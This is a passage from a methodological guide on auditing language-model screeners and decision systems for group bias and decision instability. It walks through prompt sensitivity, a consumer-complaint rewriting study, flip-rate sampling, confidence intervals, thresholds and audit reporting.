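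BBQ's usual scoring also favours models that decline to answer. When the text doesn't settle the answer, the formula multiplies the bias among the model's answers that name a group by the share of questions on which it named one. A model that declined 95% of the time and followed the stereotype the other 5% would get a bias score of only 5 out of 100.

Jev's probabilities can reveal a preference that its chosen answers don't. One BBQ question asks whether a judge or a line cook speaks proper English, without giving any evidence. Jev gave "can't answer" a probability of 0.64, the judge 0.36 and the cook 0.00. An audit of the chosen answer would find no bias here, but an organisation that ranked people by their probabilities would put the judge first.

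Jev's bias scores leaned further towards the stereotype in all 11 categories when Mozo Quesada and colleagues calculated them from its probabilities rather than its chosen answers. *When the Top Answer Decides* (2026) also compares the two measures, for Jev and five open decision models. An assessor should test whichever output the organisation acts on, or both if it uses both.

Good results on a familiar test may not carry over to new wording. Imperatrice and colleagues found that Jev answered a well-known probability problem correctly every time, but broke the same rule of probability every time in an adapted version. One audit may also not cover every customer, even though Jev's provider, TypeSafe AI, says that "the same weights serve every account", as *When the Top Answer Decides* reports. Each customer writes its own questions and options, and the four audits give good reason to think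 these affect the result.

### When the prompt matters less

Other studies found much steadier results. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether a reversal reported in an earlier study of charitable aid also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. In the earlier study, models favoured minority applicants when they rated aid requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when they ranked the requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models, with applications that differed only in the applicant's name.

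The reversal didn't appear. None of the 36 comparisons planned in advance showed a significant demographic effect after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They also planted disparities of known size in the data, and their method detected these in proportion to their size, so it could find an effect. But the first applicant in a list gained an advantage as large as any demographic effect they measured. An auditor who always listed one group first could have mistaken that advantage for demographic bias.

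This fits earlier findings by Castleman and colleagues on hiring and by Messing on safety judgments, where the prompt's wording made little difference to overall results.

One possible explanation is that a full application gives a model more relevant information than a short question about stereotypes, so the format has less influence. No study here tests this directly. An assessor can't assume either that a hiring prompt will be stable or that it will be as unstable as a BBQ question.

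Demographic effects can also be larger than ordinary noise. In *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*, Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had 18 models assess 3,000 real call-centre transcripts by answering yes-or-no questions about the agent, such as whether the agent had greeted the customer. The researchers then changed details of the agent's identity and counted how many answers changed.

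| Change to the transcript | Answers that changed, average of 18 models |
|---|---|
| Robustness check, apparently a plain repeat | 3.80% |
| Name suggesting another ethnicity | 6.02% |
| Name and pronouns of another gender | 6.78% |
| Name suggesting another ethnicity, plus cues in the agent's speech | 9.71% |

As with rewording, only the excess over the repeat baseline counts as evidence of an effect. For gender, the excess is about three percentage points, which suggests that the agent's identity affected the models' decisions.

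This still doesn't show that either gender did worse, because the study counts changes in both directions and these may cancel out. To find a disparity, an assessor also needs the net change.

A plain repeat is also too lenient a baseline for some swaps. Adding a few Spanish words to an agent's speech changes the wording as well as the apparent ethnicity, and some answers might change after any edit of that size. A better baseline would be replacing a name with another from the same group or, for speech cues, making an equally large edit that suggests no particular group.

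### Choosing and reporting audit prompts

The deployed prompt should take priority because it produces the decisions people receive. If its impact ratio is 0.70, that is still a warning sign even when other prompts give better results. An outside auditor who can't see the prompt, which vendors often keep secret, can still test it by submitting CVs through the product.

Repeating the audit with other prompts shows how much the verdict depends on details the vendor might change. Useful alternatives include the previous version of the instructions, one with the criteria in another order, and one with a different answer format. All versions should apply the same standard, because changing it, for example from "should be interviewed" to "meets the minimum requirements", tests a different policy.

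The assessor should choose these prompts before seeing any results. Otherwise, a vendor could try twenty wordings and publish the most flattering one. Vladimirova and colleagues propose a "Fairness Card" that lists the prompts, settings, number of runs and scoring method, and explains what happened to cases the model refused to answer. They concede that a vendor could still choose favourable prompts, so an independent auditor should help select them.

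Suppose an assessor tests five prompts on the same applicants and gets ratios of 0.70, 0.78, 0.82, 0.85 and 0.91. The average is 0.81, above the four-fifths threshold, but two of the prompts fall below it. The assessor should therefore report all five ratios with the average and identify the deployed prompt. If that prompt's ratio is 0.85, the current system passes, but the vendor should repeat the test before making even a small edit to the instructions.

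The spread might also come from noise between runs. With 200 applicants per group, selection rates of about 30% and 24%, and a flip rate of 10%, repeated runs of a single prompt would give ratios with a standard deviation of about 0.07. The five ratios above have a standard deviation of 0.08. If the wording had no effect, a spread at least that wide would still occur about a quarter of the time.

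With 2,000 applicants per group, the standard deviation from repeated runs would be only about 0.02, so the same five ratios would be strong evidence that the wording matters. An assessor with 200 applicants per group can instead average several runs of each prompt.

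## Separating group disparity from individual arbitrariness

A ratio between groups doesn't show whether one person's decision would hold, even if the ratio is based on many prompts. Priest's November 2026 study of consumer complaints measures both group disparity and the stability of individual decisions on the same cases. It is worth following in full because it also combines repeats, rewording, reordering and a check for updates in one audit.

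### How the study works

Writing style varies with age, education and income, so a system that responds to it can treat groups differently even when it is given no demographic details.

To test for this, Priest had two language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, each rewrite 1,000 complaints in 36 styles, producing 72,000 versions. The styles combine two ages, three settings (urban, suburban and rural), two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. Priest told the models to keep every fact and change only the voice.

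Three systems then chose between no action, action without money and a payment. Each GPT model decided on the versions it had written, and Jev, the System One decision model, decided on both sets. Priest also had Jev score the same 1,000 texts twice and presented it with the three remedies in all six possible orders. Because the two GPT models had independently written versions in every style, the study could also compare two rewrites meant to sound like the same person.

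Priest explored 2,000 complaints, then fixed the main hypotheses and the analysis, and ran that analysis once on 1,000 different complaints that no model had rewritten or scored before. This prevents a researcher from presenting a pattern found in the results as a prediction. Priest labels the disagreement rates and the breakdown of the variation below as later additions.

### Small group gaps and larger individual differences

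Complaints written in older, college-educated and higher-status styles received slightly more generous remedies, while those in urban, suburban and rural styles showed no detectable difference. Payment rates differed by less than 0.5 percentage points in every comparison. The largest gap was GPT-4o-mini's 0.47 points between college and high-school styles, or about 887 payments per 10,000 complaints in one style and 840 in the other, an adverse impact ratio of 0.95.

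Individual decisions varied more:

| System | Versions that got a payment | Chance that two versions of a complaint get different payment decisions | Payments that another style would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 22% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 28% |
| Jev, on GPT-4o-mini's versions | 8.6% | 3.3% | 19% |
| Jev, on GPT-5-mini's versions | 11.4% | 2.6% | 11% |

The last column follows from the other two. In half of the disagreements, the first version gets the payment and the second doesn't. For GPT-4o-mini, that is 1.9% of all pairs. The first version is paid in 8.6% of pairs, so someone who was paid had a 22% chance of not being paid if their version had been written in another style. The disagreement rate looks low partly because payments are rare.

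Simple arithmetic explains how both results can be true. Take *n* complaints, each written in two styles. Suppose *x* of them get a payment only in the first style and *y* only in the second. Then:

group gap = (*x* − *y*) ÷ *n*

disagreement = (*x* + *y*) ÷ *n*

With 1,000 complaints, *x* = 21 and *y* = 17 give a gap of 0.4 points and a disagreement rate of 3.8%. If *x* and *y* are both 19, the gap is zero and the disagreement rate is still 3.8%. If all 38 changes favour the first style, the gap is 3.8 points. A small gap therefore does not show how many individual decisions change. A low disagreement rate does guarantee a small gap, because the gap between two styles can never exceed their disagreement rate.

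Detecting a small gap takes a lot of data. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh et al., 2026), a study of clinical AI agents, recommends a test that compares *x* with *y* and ignores cases where the decisions agree. With one run of each style and the 21–17 split above, the test would need about 9,100 complaints to find a statistically significant difference. Priest detected the gap with 1,000 because each complaint had 18 college and 18 high-school versions, which narrowed the 95% interval for the gap to 0.08–0.83 points. *Instability Floors* also warns that a test of direction can miss real effects that run opposite ways in different cases, which is another reason to report the disagreement rate beside it.

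The two measures can also change independently when a system changes. *Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) compared models with written reasoning on and off, in nine combinations of model and dataset. Reasoning widened the group gap in four, narrowed it in four and left it about the same in one. But in all nine, it increased the share of decisions that changed when the person's demographic details changed. Reasoning introduced 3,508 of these decision changes and removed 620. Someone who looked only at group gaps would have concluded that reasoning made the model QwQ fairer on census data and less fair on COMPAS.

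AI agents that can ask for more information need a further measure. Morla and colleagues also record whether an agent asks some groups for more evidence than others before deciding the same case, because the extra requests are a burden even if the final decisions match.

### Where the variation comes from

Jev returns probabilities, so Priest could measure small changes that a single label would hide. One measure is how much probability would have to move between remedies to turn the first output into the second. It averaged 0.021 when Jev scored the same text twice and 0.058 when the options appeared in reverse order. It averaged 0.091 for two rewrites in the same style and 0.092 for two rewrites in different styles. A fresh rewrite therefore moved about nine percentage points of probability whether or not the imagined writer changed.

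Those pairs of rewrites came from different models, so a difference between the models could be masking a consistent effect of style. Priest therefore also split the variation into components. Each complaint has 36 × 2 × 6 = 432 payment probabilities, one for each combination of style, rewriting model and option order. An invented complaint with only four shows how the split works:

| | Young style | Old style | Average |
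|---|---|---|---|
| First rewriting model | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Second rewriting model | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The row averages differ by 0.08, so the choice of rewriting model matters a great deal. The column averages are equal, so style has no effect common to both models' rewrites. These averages leave 0.01 in each cell unexplained, because the old style did slightly better in the first model's version and slightly worse in the second's. The full calculation does this for all 1,000 complaints at once, adds option order, and corrects each component for noise from the others.

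| Source of the variation within a complaint | Share |
|---|---|
| Style effects that appear in both models' rewrites | 1.6% |
| Which model did the rewriting | 47% |
| One model's rewrite of one complaint in one style | 39% |
| Option order and noise between runs | 12% |

Almost all of the 1.6% comes from styles that help some complaints and hurt others. Style effects that apply equally to every complaint account for only 0.04%.

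The 47% also affects payments. When Jev picked the most likely remedy, it awarded payment in 6.6% of the versions that GPT-4o-mini wrote and 7.9% of those that GPT-5-mini wrote, although both models retold the same 1,000 stories. This 1.3-point difference is nearly three times the largest gap between styles.

This could matter outside the laboratory because many complainants already use language models. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang et al., 2025) estimates that by August 2024 language models had written or substantially edited about 18% of the text in complaints to the same US bureau. If the pattern holds for real complaints, a customer's choice of chatbot could affect the remedy more than the customer's apparent education does.

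The design can't show exactly what the 39% consists of, because each model wrote each style of each complaint only once. If the old-style version of a complaint scores higher in one model's rewrite, the cause could be a lucky phrase or something in how that model imagines older people. Priest thinks it is mostly lucky phrasing. A second rewrite by the same model in the same style would separate the two, because a lucky phrase is unlikely to recur.

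Two rewriting models are also a very small sample of possible writers. In the simulated ratings in Kishore (2026), *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, the estimated variance between three models was 0.077, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 4.1. Priest's interval for the 47% is only 42–52%, but it comes from resampling the complaints, so it leaves out the possibility that a third rewriting model would behave quite differently. More complaints wouldn't fix this, just as, in Messing's formula, more cases don't help a test with only one prompt.

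Option order affected Jev's answers more here than in the earlier tests on questions about social groups. Jev gave the same remedy in all six orders for only 85% of texts. The two results use different measures of change, and the complaint task also had no "can't answer" option.

### Checks on the result

Priest used positive controls, which are changes to the facts of a complaint, to check that the systems responded to the text. GPT-4o-mini edited 200 complaints to either add a bank error or put the customer at fault. On a scale from 0 (no action) to 2 (payment), the added error raised the average remedy by 1.17 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.89 for GPT-5-mini and 0.76 for Jev.

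The difference between the stronger and weaker stories was 49, 387 and 75 times each system's largest style gap. The 387 is GPT-5-mini's, and it is so high because that system's style gap was tiny. GPT-5-mini's payment decisions also disagreed most often. A system can therefore respond strongly to the facts and show almost no group gap, yet still treat individual cases inconsistently.

The two outside models that checked the rewrites for changed facts, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, gave the same verdict on 84.5% of them, yet their Cohen's kappa was only 0.16. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

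kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0.16 implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 82%, since both models passed most rewrites.

Kappa can be misleadingly low when one verdict is rare. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, describe two vets who agreed on 53 of 60 dogs' eyes (88%) but had a kappa of 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that both verdicts were equally common, with the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. They suggest also calculating agreement on the rare verdict alone, which is twice the share that both raters flagged, divided by the sum of the shares that each flagged. With the flag rates given earlier for Priest's rewrites, it is 2 × 1.8 ÷ (3.3 + 11.7), or 24%. The auditors therefore really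 did disagree, and their success with planted errors doesn't prove that they can judge a subtle change of emphasis.

Priest then removed every rewrite that either model had flagged or whose dollar amounts had changed. GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate fell only from 5.0% to 4.7%, and Jev's from 3.3% to 3.0%. This check covered 40 complaints, and Jev's interval is consistent with a reduction of nearly half. Changed facts probably explain little of the instability, but the evidence for this is stronger for GPT-4o-mini than for Jev.

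Finally, Priest checked for a silent model update, since the main decisions date from October 19, 2026 and the mitigation tests from October 21. GPT-4o-mini and Jev decided all 36 versions of 100 complaints again on a single day. Jev's new outputs differed from the old ones by 0.020 on average, about the same as its ordinary noise of 0.021. GPT-4o-mini gave the same remedy 97.2% of the time, with no overall shift towards more or less generous ones. An update during those few days is therefore unlikely, but the check does not cover later months.

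Noise between runs limits the main result. GPT-4o-mini changed 2.8% of its remedies on identical text at temperature zero, so some of its 3.8% disagreement between styles is probably noise. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first counts any change of remedy and the second counts only changes in payment. GPT-5-mini had no repeat test, so nobody can tell how much of its 6.3% disagreement comes from the wording. The texts weren't unusually hard to decide consistently, since Jev disagreed on only 2.6% of pairs from the same set.

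### Rewriting every complaint in one style

If style causes the gaps, removing it should close them. Priest first examined which features of the writing were associated with the gaps in GPT-4o-mini's scores. College styles scored 0.032 higher than high-school styles on the 0–2 scale. Delivery, such as vocabulary, grammar and politeness, accounted for 0.014 of this difference, the organisation of the account for 0.010 and its content for 0.002. These are statistical associations between overlapping features, so they can't show that better grammar caused a better remedy, but they suggested a fix.

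GPT-4o-mini rewrote all 36 versions of 500 complaints into plain, polite English with events in date order, and the systems then decided the complaints using these standardised texts. The education gap in GPT-4o-mini's decisions fell by 94%, from 0.031 to 0.002, and the socioeconomic gap fell by 87%, from 0.024 to 0.003.

The effect on payments was smaller. The education gap fell from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points (78%) and the socioeconomic gap from 0.80 to 0.42 (48%). The intervals for the remaining gaps all include zero, but a firm that promised customers a 90% reduction would be relying on the scale on which the method performs better.

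For Jev, the same rewriting reversed two gaps. Older styles had scored 0.015 higher than younger ones and now scored 0.012 lower. College styles went from 0.008 higher to 0.007 lower. A firm that tested the rewriting on GPT-4o-mini and then used it with Jev would have replaced each of these disparities with one of about the same size in the opposite direction.

The standardising rewrite did not make individual decisions detectably steadier. The average difference between two versions of a complaint went from 0.147 to 0.138 for GPT-4o-mini, which is within the margin of error, and from 0.084 to 0.085 for Jev. Priest attributes this to the rewrite being one more rewording, which can remove the cue about the writer but still introduce a phrase that changes the result.

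Standardising has drawbacks for complainants too. Both systems responded to the facts about as strongly as before, but at least one of the outside models flagged a material change in 6.5% of the standardised texts. The rewriting also made complaints less emotional, and distress can be a sign that a customer is vulnerable. Priest recommends keeping the original text for the record and for any human reviewer.

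### Averaging scores and averaging decisions

Instability calls for a different remedy, and the obvious one is to average several decisions. Priest had each version rewritten in three standard styles, made a decision on each rewrite, and averaged the three decisions. The difference between versions fell by 18% for GPT-4o-mini and 19% for Jev. Part of this drop would occur even if the style never changed, because an average of three decisions varies less than a single decision.

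For payments, a majority vote across the three styles reduced disagreement from 4.1% to 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 2.3% to 1.9% for Jev. These are relative reductions of 12% and 17%, not far below the improvement in the scores, but the GPT-4o-mini result is also compatible with no improvement.

The contrast is much greater when a probability score replaces a label. In Jev's outputs for GPT-4o-mini's versions, unpredictable differences between styles accounted for 20% of the variation in the most likely remedy but 6% in the average remedy. Yet a payment rule based on Jev's probabilities gave conflicting decisions 3.3% of the time, compared with 3.8% for GPT-4o-mini's plain label, a difference that could be due to chance. Averaging Jev's probabilities over all six option orders lowered the rate only to 3.2%.

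Smoother scores help so little because the decision still depends on a threshold. Suppose the versions of a complaint have payment probabilities spread evenly between 0.10 and 0.20, and the firm pays at 0.15 or above. If averaging halves the spread, to between 0.125 and 0.175, half of the versions still fall on each side of the threshold.

Voting over repeated runs has the same weakness. It makes decisions more consistent when the agent usually gives the same answer, but not when its answers are evenly split. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a clinical agent ten times on each of 16 invented patients and found that two runs disagreed on 8.7% of decisions. A majority vote over five runs cut this to 5.3%. If an agent recommends a treatment on 10% of runs, two single runs disagree 18% of the time, and two five-run votes disagree 1.7% of the time. If it recommends the treatment on half of its runs,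 both disagree half the time.

Some apparent noise comes from unclear instructions. The least stable decision in that study was whether to advise caution with controlled drugs, and the researchers had given the agent no criteria for it. Before adding more runs, an assessor should check that the instructions define the decision well enough for two careful people to agree on it.

A firm could instead send the least certain cases to a person. Priest tested whether referring the 20% of complaints Jev was least certain about would single out particular writing styles, and detected no such effect. The study didn't test whether human reviewers would decide those cases more consistently.

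An assessor would judge the standard style a success for GPT-4o-mini by group gaps alone, but a failure by disagreement alone. Assessors should therefore report both measures, before and after every fix, for the payments or interviews that people receive.

### How far the findings extend

A language model produced the writing styles by imitating older or less educated people, and Priest didn't compare them with real writing. The study also left out race, dialect and English as a second language. Liang and colleagues found slightly more AI-assisted writing in complaints from areas with fewer college graduates (19.9% of the text, against 17.4% elsewhere), so some of the people whose writing the study simulates as plain and error-prone may be submitting polished text.

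The prompt may also have influenced the results by telling every system that about 3% of complaints end in a payment, regardless of the product. According to the *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) from the CFPB, the US bureau that runs the complaints database, firms reported paying in 12% of credit card complaints in 2025, 10% of checking or savings account complaints and 2% of mortgage complaints. The overall figure was below 1%, because complaints about credit reports made up 88% of the total and almost never led to a payment. If the low figure in the prompt led the systems to award fewer payments, it probably also reduced the gaps and the disagreement. A card issuer that put its own rate in the prompt would need to test that version separately.

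Priest chose the limits for counting the gaps as small after seeing the main results, and therefore uses them to describe size, not as a pass mark. The limit for payments is one percentage point. A limit in percentage points becomes more lenient as payments become rarer. With payment rates of 3% and 2%, the gap is one point, but the adverse impact ratio is 0.67.

The half-point figure also makes the group result look more settled than it is. When Priest pooled the 1,000 held-out complaints with the 2,000 exploratory ones, GPT-4o-mini's socioeconomic gap was 0.84 points, with an interval extending to 1.11. Since the held-out gap was below half a point, the gap among the exploratory complaints must have been about one point.

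Both GPT models are also small, and the GPT-4o-mini snapshot is old, dating from July 2024. The GPT-5-mini snapshot dates from August 2025. Larger models may well be more stable, as in the medical test by Chandak and colleagues, where rewording more of a phrase made almost no difference. But that test left the rest of each case unchanged.

OpenAI will shut down GPT-5-mini on December 11, 2026 and GPT-4o-mini on January 14, 2027. After that, its ordinary customers can't repeat the parts of the study that used those models. They can still run a newer model on the same complaints, because Priest has released the rewritten texts, prompts and code.

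## Designing the consistency test and reporting the result

Few assessors could test 72,000 rewritten texts, as Priest did, but a much smaller test can separate the same sources of instability. For example, a hypothetical employer received 10,000 applications last year. Its screener scores each CV out of 100, and the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 60. The scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so about 1,600 people get an interview. The standard error of measurement is 2 points.

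### Choosing the cases

The sample needs many CVs near the cut-off, because most flips happen there. About 19% of this employer's applicants score between 56 and 64. If the noise also follows a bell curve, two new runs would give different decisions on about 24% of these CVs and about 1% of the others.

The assessor draws 250 CVs at random from the close group and 250 from the rest, then weights each result by that group's share of applicants:

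overall flip rate = 0.19 × 24% + 0.81 × 1% = 5.4%

Without the weights, the figure would be 12.5%, more than double the rate that real applicants face. Including more close cases also makes the estimate more precise. With two runs per CV, the margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for 500 CVs drawn at random from all applicants. Last year's scores should be used only to sort the CVs into groups. The test needs new runs because some CVs were in the close group by chance.

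The assessor can't tell from real CVs whether the screener responds to qualifications, because nobody knows the right decisions. The assessor therefore also needs some control cases, made by removing required qualifications from a CV or adding preferred ones. The stronger candidate then has every qualification the weaker one has and more, so the right order is clear. When Castleman and colleagues built such pairs, Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better-qualified candidate in 96% of them.

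Controls also identify screeners that are consistent only because they ignore the evidence. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from a CV for a software engineering job, and MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5. But when they asked the same model only to shortlist or reject, it shortlisted both versions on all 20 runs, giving a flip rate of zero on those CVs.

### Dividing the budget

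Each of the 500 CVs appears in four wordings, the original and three checked rewrites. The instructions list the hiring criteria in two orders, and the screener decides each combination three times:

500 × 4 × 2 × 3 = 12,000 decisions

Pairs of runs that differ in only one respect then give a separate flip rate for repeats, for wording and for order.

If the budget won't cover this, the assessor should first cut the repeats from three to two, which saves 4,000 decisions. As with the adverse impact ratio, extra repeats reduce only the noise between runs. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives the same result for models used as judges. In Kishore's example with simulated ratings, one run with one prompt and one model had a reliability of 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Five runs raised it to 0.78, but four prompts with one run each raised it to 0.84 with fewer calls.

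Two repeats are the minimum, however. With only one, the assessor couldn't tell a wording effect from ordinary noise.

The assessor can next reduce the number of decisions by testing the second order only with the original wording. Each CV then has five versions instead of eight, and the total falls to 5,000 decisions. The assessor can no longer see whether order matters more for some wordings than for others, but still gets a flip rate for each source. The number of CVs should be reduced only as a last resort.

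IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's technology regulator, suggests another way to reduce the number of runs, by running everything once and repeating only a targeted subset, such as borderline cases. In the example, this would find most of the flips but miss about one in seven. The missed flips come from CVs that looked clear the first time, and they are the hardest to explain to an applicant.

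A pilot can show whether this order of cuts suits a particular system. Running fifty CVs twice in all eight versions produces 800 decisions. The assessor then estimates how much each factor contributes to the variation and uses a decision study to project the precision of different designs. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) recommends such a study to decide whether an audit needs more repeats, more models or both. The savings can be large. In Messing's safety test, three prompts and three judging models cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. Five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cut it by only a further 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

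The wording of the instructions needs a separate test. Each CV has its own three rewrites, so the main test covers 1,500 different rewrites. But all the CVs share the same instructions, so four versions of the instructions are a sample of four, however many CVs the assessor adds. Kishore recommends six to ten versions, with two experts confirming that they are equivalent. Estimating the adverse impact ratio also takes more applicants than estimating the flip rate. Running six versions once each on 2,000 applicants, 1,000 from each group, takes another 12,000 decisions.

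### How many cases are enough

For a random sample with two runs per case, the number of cases needed to estimate a flip rate *F* to within a margin *m*, at 95% confidence, is:

*n* = 1.96² × *F*(1 − *F*) ÷ *m*²

| Expected flip rate | Margin | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 points | about 456 |
| 5% | 1 point | about 1,825 |
| 10% | 2 points | about 864 |
| 2% | 1 point | about 753 |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many cases. An assessor who wants the same precision for each group needs the full number of cases from each. With 250 cases per group, the difference between flip rates of 5% and 8% could easily be due to chance.

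IMDA suggests at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one. Those numbers are meant to cover a topic but are too small to measure a flip rate well. At a flip rate of 5%, 50 cases give a margin of error of 6 percentage points.

A test with no flips does not show that the true flip rate is zero. If the rate were 1%, 300 cases would produce no flips about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049), so the upper 95% confidence bound is close to 1%. In general, when a test finds no flips, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of cases, or 6% for 50 cases. Detecting rare failures therefore requires very large tests. IMDA estimates that detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts, but the correct number is about 92,000, because 10,000 prompts would give only a 63% chance of seeing even one failure.

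Repeats of one case don't count as independent cases. Suppose 10% of CVs are coin tosses and the rest never flip, so the flip rate is 5%. An assessor has 4,000 decisions to spend:

- With 2,000 CVs run twice each, the margin is about 1 point.
- With 100 CVs run 40 times each, there are also 2,000 separate pairs of runs, and a careless calculation would again give a margin of 1 point. The real margin is about 3 points, because a sample of 100 could easily contain anything from 4 to 16 of the coin-toss CVs.

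A safe way to calculate the interval is to resample whole CVs, keeping all the runs of each CV together.

*New Report*, a February 2026 summary from NIST, the US standards agency, likewise distinguishes accuracy on the questions tested from accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The estimate for the larger population has a wider uncertainty interval, and an impact assessment usually needs that interval.

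### Setting limits before the test

The employer should decide what flip rate it will accept before anyone sees a result. IMDA allows an organisation to change a limit afterwards if it has evidence and documents the reason, but warns that thresholds "should not be quietly changed to achieve a pass".

Official guidance gives little help in setting a maximum flip rate. IMDA rejects a universal baseline and leaves each organisation to set its own. *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU and the US, calls for several trials per item but proposes no maximum. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the agency's own draft practices, which were open for comment until March 31, 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026)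 urges NIST to treat reliability as a goal in its own right. It says reliability thresholds should inform deployment decisions, as they do in aviation, but doesn't suggest a figure either.

The employer therefore has to work out its own limit, and can start with what is at stake. A flip rate of 5.4% means that 540 of the 10,000 applicants would get a different result on a second run. Half of them, 270 people, would lose an interview, which is about one in six of those invited. A company might tolerate this for a job it advertises every month, but the same rate would be much harder to defend for a benefit that someone needs to pay the rent. The Princeton researchers also argue for a stricter standard when a system acts alone than when it assists a person.

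Some failures should have a limit of zero, which IMDA calls a hard gate. Here, the employer could allow no rejections of control CVs that have all the required qualifications and several preferred ones. Even if none of 300 such CVs were rejected, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%.

The limit should also account for how many people are near the cut-off. If next year's applicants are more alike and 30% of them score between 56 and 64, the overall flip rate rises to 7.9% even though the screener is no noisier. Separate limits for close and clear cases avoid this problem. The employer might accept a flip rate of 25% among close CVs and 2% among the others, as well as 5% overall.

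A useful comparison for two runs of one screener is a trained recruiter deciding the same CVs twice, a few weeks apart. Disagreement between two recruiters is the wrong comparison because it reflects their different standards as well as each one's inconsistency.

The recruiters can also show whether the screener's scores are reasonable. Kishore lists three common benchmarks from educational testing, which came from Williamson and colleagues in 2012:

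- Agreement between the model and a human rater, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more, is at least 0.70.
- That agreement is no more than 0.10 below the agreement between two human raters.
- The model's average score is within 0.15 standard deviations of the human average.

These are the closest thing to an established numerical standard, but they measure agreement with people rather than stability. They can also miss a bias. Kishore's simulated model scores passed all three, even though Kishore had built in a bonus for longer answers.

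The pass criterion also has to allow for the margin of error. If a test of 500 random CVs finds a flip rate of 4%, the 95% interval runs from 2.3% to 5.7%, so the test doesn't establish that the true rate is below 5%. The employer should test more CVs or treat the result as inconclusive.

### What to do when the system fails

The invented screener's flip rate of 5.4% exceeds the employer's overall limit of 5%. IMDA advises fixing such inconsistency before comparing groups. That is sensible before launch, but if a system is already in use, the assessor still has to report how it has treated each group.

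The easiest fixes are clearer criteria and, where the provider allows it, a lower temperature. On one small model, Larsen found that a single run matched the majority label 90.3% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 98.7% at zero. Using three runs at a temperature of 1 raised agreement to only 94.8%. But Kishore points out that lowering the temperature doesn't reduce sensitivity to wording.

Another option is to run each CV five times and take the majority decision. If a single run selects an applicant 70% of the time, the chance that at least three of five runs do so is:

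10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

If a single run selects an applicant 70% of the time, a majority vote over five runs selects that applicant 84% of the time. An applicant at 30% falls to 16%, and one at 50% stays at 50%. Raising the 70% applicant to 95% takes 15 runs, and raising an applicant at 55% to 95% takes about 270. Voting can't correct a bias that every run shares, such as one caused by the order of the criteria.

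When a system compares candidates directly, the employer can run each comparison in both orders and accept a winner only if the same person wins both times. If the system scores one CV at a time, the employer can average its scores over different orders of the criteria, though the same approach barely reduced disagreement in Priest's complaints study.

For close cases, referral to a person is more effective. If a recruiter decides every CV that scores between 56 and 64, the software passes only those above the band and rejects only those below it. For a CV with an average score of 60, this reduces the share of pairs of runs in which the software passes it once and rejects it once from half to about 0.1%. The recruiter has to read about 1,900 CVs. A band from 58 to 62 halves that number but raises the share of opposite results to about 5%.

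The band should depend on the score, because models are poor at recognising when to refer a case. The Princeton researchers found that most AI agents couldn't tell which tasks they would get wrong. The recruiter shouldn't see the score before deciding. Roy and colleagues cite an experiment in which biased model recommendations changed the decisions of the people who reviewed them. Recruiters are inconsistent too, so the assessor should give them some of the same CVs twice and measure their flip rate.

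Any fix creates a different system, which needs its own test. If the employer adopts five-run votes, the assessor has to compare one five-run vote with another. The assessor also has to recalculate the adverse impact ratio, because removing noise can lower it. The International Network recommends tuning a system on one set of cases and reporting results from another. An employer that edits its instructions until the system passes on the original 500 CVs has not shown that it would pass on others.

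Sometimes the employer should not deploy the screener. A referral band can't fix a screener that changes its decisions on clear cases or fails the control CVs. And if the band has to cover half the applicants, the employer may as well have people read every CV.

### Why a fixed seed is not a fix

A vendor may offer to fix the random seed instead. When this works, the same CV gets the same decision every time and the measured flip rate falls to zero. But if the screener would select an applicant on half of all seeds, that applicant's result is just as arbitrary as before, and harder to notice. Seed 42 might give an interview and seed 43 a rejection, and nothing about the job makes 42 the better choice.

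Messing makes a similar point about temperature zero, which hides the model's uncertainty without removing it.

A vendor that fixes the seed can also choose one that makes its audit result look better. In the earlier example with 200 applicants per group, the adverse impact ratio had a standard deviation of 0.07 across repeated runs. A vendor that tried 20 seeds and kept the best could typically report a ratio about 0.13 above the average, but the advantage would disappear with the next applicants.

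The employer should record the seed in case someone disputes a decision, but the assessor should measure the flip rate across many different seeds. A five-run vote also needs a different seed for each run, or all five votes may be identical.

### What the report should contain

A reader should be able to repeat the test and see how much each result could vary. For the invented screener, the main entries might look like this:

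| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Model snapshot, full instructions, settings, parser, host, cut-off of 60 |
| Dates | Limits agreed February 20, tests run March 2–13 at different times of day |
| Cases | 500 of last year's 10,000 applicants, half of them close to the cut-off, results weighted |
| Flip rate by source | Repeats 5.4%, reworded CVs 8.1%, reordered criteria 6.0% |
| Flip rate by group, repeats | Group A 5.1%, group B 5.7%, no detectable difference |
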